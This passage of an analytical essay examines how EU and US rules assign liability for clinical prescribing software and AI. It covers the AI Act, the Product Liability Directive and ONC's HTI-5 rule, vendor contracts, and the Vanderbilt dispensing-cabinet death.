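Europe has no matching exemption. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that prescribing software is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect interactions, contraindications and excessive doses. The first tool in the table would probably count as a device there, so its maker would have to follow the ranking of remedies.

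The US rules may change again. In August 2026 the FDA published a nonbinding discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and asked for comments. The paper suggests judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports this idea in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Both are sensible things to measure. An agent that signs methotrexate orders would score high on both, and a tool that suggests a laxative would score low on both.

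### Rules that point at users and hospitals

The European AI Act divides duties between "providers", which develop AI systems, and "deployers", which use them at work. Hospitals and doctors in private practice are both deployers. EU legislators amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The regulation came into force three days later.

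| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy among staff | Makers and hospitals | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Instructions for use, and a design that people can oversee | Makers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Following the instructions, and assigning competent people to oversee the system | Hospitals that use high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

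The earlier date covers uses the Act lists individually, including emergency triage of patients. The later date covers AI in products that already need outside safety assessment, such as most medical devices that use AI. Before the amendments, these duties would have applied from August 2026 and August 2027. The amendments delayed only some of a hospital's duties under the Act. The AI literacy duty already applied when they passed, and they withdrew nothing already in force. The European Commission had proposed replacing this duty on organisations with a requirement for governments to encourage AI literacy.

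Under the Act, deployers that control a high-risk system's input data must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring precise requests. Legislators probably had patient data in mind more than a doctor's typing, so applying the duty to the words "methotrexate 15 mg" would be a stretch. It more obviously applies to a hospital that connects an AI system to an out-of-date medication list.

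Much of the burden of human oversight falls on the maker rather than the doctor, because the maker has to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, reject its output and stay aware of automation bias. The Act also has its own version of the device ranking, with design first and information and training last. The maker of a high-risk system therefore couldn't rely on the hospital's literacy course to deal with a fault that the maker could have removed.

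In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license American doctors, issued guidance that makes physicians ultimately responsible for their use of AI and accountable for harm that results. Under the guidance, physicians should be able to explain why they followed or rejected an AI recommendation. The guidance isn't law, but it may influence how boards handle complaints.

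The boards have good reason to start with the doctor's responsibility, since they can discipline doctors but have no power over software companies. Patients would also be worse off if doctors could excuse any bad order by blaming the computer. But problems arise when a hospital or court treats the doctor as the only one responsible. If 30 doctors at one hospital sign the same wrong default, disciplining them all leaves that default in place for the next doctor.

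### Rules that point at makers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI and software supplied over the internet. A patient injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless, but must still prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them.

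A court deciding whether a product is defective has to consider its reasonably foreseeable use. Doctors have left frequencies off orders for decades, so a maker whose software silently chose "daily" would struggle to argue that the doctor should have typed more. The maker's liability to the patient also isn't reduced because someone else contributed to the harm, such as a doctor who signed the order without reading it. The maker can try to recover some of the money from that doctor or the hospital afterwards.

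A court can reduce the award if the patient was at fault, which could matter for chatbots that patients use directly. The chatbot's maker might argue that a patient who bled after taking ibuprofen should have mentioned their blood thinner. The omission is hard to see as a fault when the patient didn't know the blood thinner mattered, particularly if the chatbot never asked.

The patient's biggest problem is proving the case, because the maker has the logs. The directive lets courts order the maker to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses. Courts can also presume a defect if the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Each country's own law still governs claims that a doctor or hospital was careless. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

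In the United States, the rule most directly aimed at makers concerns testing. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health records. ONC's *Safety-enhanced design* (2024) sets out a criterion that requires developers to apply user-centred design to functions such as drug ordering, interaction checks and decision support, and to test each function on at least ten people.

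If a screen confuses one user in ten, a test with ten participants has a 65% chance of revealing the problem at least once. If the screen causes an error once in 1,000 uses and each participant tries it once, the chance is only 1%. The test also can't reveal problems that a hospital's own settings introduce later.

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the criterion altogether. The law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* summarises ONC's reasons: most developers already followed these practices, few people used the published results, and certification cost too much to justify. ONC changed course in the final rule, released on 26 October 2026. It removed 14 of the 60 criteria, revised seven and left 39 unchanged. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ONC kept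 a baseline for usability.

That baseline looks lower than before. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investor newsletter, reports that safety-enhanced design stays but moves from laboratory testing to attestation, so a developer would declare that it had followed the process without having to prove it through a test. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from Congress's auditors, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, with a few provisions following on 1 January.

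ONC expects developers to spend the time they save on what hospitals need. In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC also predicts more competition and more choice for buyers. That may happen, but a hospital can choose a safer product only if it can tell which one is safer. Gayed notes that ONC kept its privacy and security criteria after health care providers, especially small and rural ones, objected that they would have to check those features themselves. The same objection applies to usability, since a rural hospital cannot run its own tests of an order screen.

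The final rule also drops the requirement for "model cards", which showed how a vendor had trained and validated its predictive tools. Pennic compares the cards to nutrition labels. This is a smaller loss, because labels are safety information, the weakest kind of remedy in the device ranking. Gayed reports that ONC also concluded that busy clinicians made little use of the cards. Hospital buyers may miss them more than doctors do.

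### What vendors' contracts say

In *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (2009), Ross Koppel, who led the Pennsylvania study of order entry, and the software designer David Kreda reported that the contracts hospitals signed for clinical software commonly left the vendor with almost no liability, even when its product had contributed to a patient's injury. Clinicians and hospitals carried the liability instead, including when they had followed the vendor's instructions exactly.

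Vendors justified this with the "learned intermediary" doctrine from drug law, under which a manufacturer can often meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then advises the patient. Applied to software, it means that a trained clinician stands between the program and the patient and should catch the program's errors. Koppel and Kreda objected that clinicians can't be expected to detect faults inside software they didn't write. A pharmacist can recognise an absurd dose but can't know that the program has dropped an allergy from the record.

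Vendors have a reasonable argument for clauses that move liability to the hospital. Hospitals change the settings, decide which alerts to switch off and train the staff, so a vendor that accepted every claim would be paying for choices it didn't make. But that argument only justifies sharing liability according to who controlled what, not moving all of it to the hospital.

Some contracts also stopped customers from talking publicly about faults, so a hospital that discovered a dangerous screen could be unable to show it to others. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and the rules ONC issued under it in 2020 now prohibit developers of certified records from restricting communication about usability, security and users' experiences, with some exceptions. ONC doesn't list this certification condition among those to be changed in its 2026 rule.

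American law generally allows a vendor and a hospital to agree on who will pay. In Europe, the new directive prevents a maker from using a contract to limit its liability to an injured patient, though the hospital could agree to reimburse the maker. A hospital that buys an AI agent should therefore find out who pays when the agent fills a gap in its instructions with a wrong guess. It should also secure access to the logs, because without them it may be unable to show that the agent guessed.

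### The Vanderbilt case

On 26 December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to fetch a sedative for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was recovering from a brain bleed and anxious about a scan. A doctor had ordered Versed, a brand name for midazolam. Vaught looked for it in an automated dispensing cabinet, a computerised drug cupboard that lists each patient's prescriptions, but the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) reports that she couldn't find it on Murphey's profile.

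She used the cabinet's override function, which gives access to drugs outside the profile, typed "VE" and selected the first match. The cabinet listed drugs by their generic names, so the one she wanted was under M. She took vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. She injected it and left. Staff found Murphey unresponsive about half an hour later, and she died the next day.

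Vaught reported her error, and the hospital fired her. It settled with the patient's family but didn't tell the medical examiner about the wrong drug, and the case became public only after an anonymous tip led to a federal inspection in 2018. Police arrested Vaught in 2019, and the state nursing board later revoked her licence. ECRI's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* recounts that a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult on 25 March 2022. The jury acquitted her of the more serious charge, reckless homicide, according to Patient Safety Solutions. She faced up to eight years in prison, but the judge gave her three years' probation.

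According to KFF Health News, prosecutors argued that this was far more than a typing error because Vaught made numerous mistakes and overlooked obvious warning signs. Versed is a liquid, but vecuronium is a powder that she had to mix first. The cap on the vial warned that it contained a paralysing agent. She didn't check the label against the order, and nobody monitored the patient after the injection. Any one of those checks could have saved Murphey, and none depended on the cabinet.

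That is a strong argument that Vaught fell well below the standard of a careful nurse, but a weaker one for a criminal conviction. Recklessness means ignoring a risk you know about, while criminal negligence means failing, to a gross degree, to notice a risk you should have noticed. The jury acquitted her of the first and convicted her of the second, so in effect it punished a failure to notice. The threat of prison may make nurses more careful in general, but it can't do much to stop a nurse who doesn't realise anything is wrong.

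Safety groups had a more practical objection. ISMP wanted the response to focus on fixing the system, and ECRI, which ISMP belongs to, headed its protest "A Travesty of Justice that Threatens Patient Safety". If nurses risk prosecution when they report errors, they may report fewer, and hospitals will learn about fewer faults. The American Nurses Association gave a similar warning, according to EBSCO's *RaDonda Vaught homicide case*. A drop in reporting seems likely, though the case can't prove it, and staff were already reporting few of their errors.

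Vanderbilt's own part is harder to excuse. The hospital controlled the cabinet's settings, and Vaught's lawyer argued that nurses there were using overrides every day, partly because of problems after the hospital installed a new health record system. A state investigator testified that the hospital carried a heavy burden of responsibility for the death, but prosecutors charged only Vaught, the nurse who had handled the drug.

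Changing the cabinet's search would be a simpler remedy than any of this. KFF Health News observes that Vaught probably wouldn't have taken the wrong drug if the cabinet had required three letters. "VER" doesn't match vecuronium, but it does match verapamil, a heart drug that could also harm a patient who doesn't need it. Three letters weren't enough in the fatal methotrexate case either, because metolazone begins with the same three. Five letters are enough to distinguish all of these names. "VERSE" would have found nothing in a list of generic names, and the empty screen would have given Vaught a reason to phone the pharmacy. If the search had included brand names, it would have led her to midazolam.

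ISMP has recommended five-letter searches, and one of the two main cabinet makers added the option in 2020, but hospitals had to switch it on. After the trial, the other maker said it would make five letters the default. ISMP's *What's Changed 1 Year after RaDonda Vaught's Conviction* cites press coverage of hospitals adopting its recommendations for the cabinets. If typing three extra letters takes a second and a half, it adds about 417 hours of nurses' time per million searches. By Judge Hand's test, that extra time is justified if it prevents even one death.
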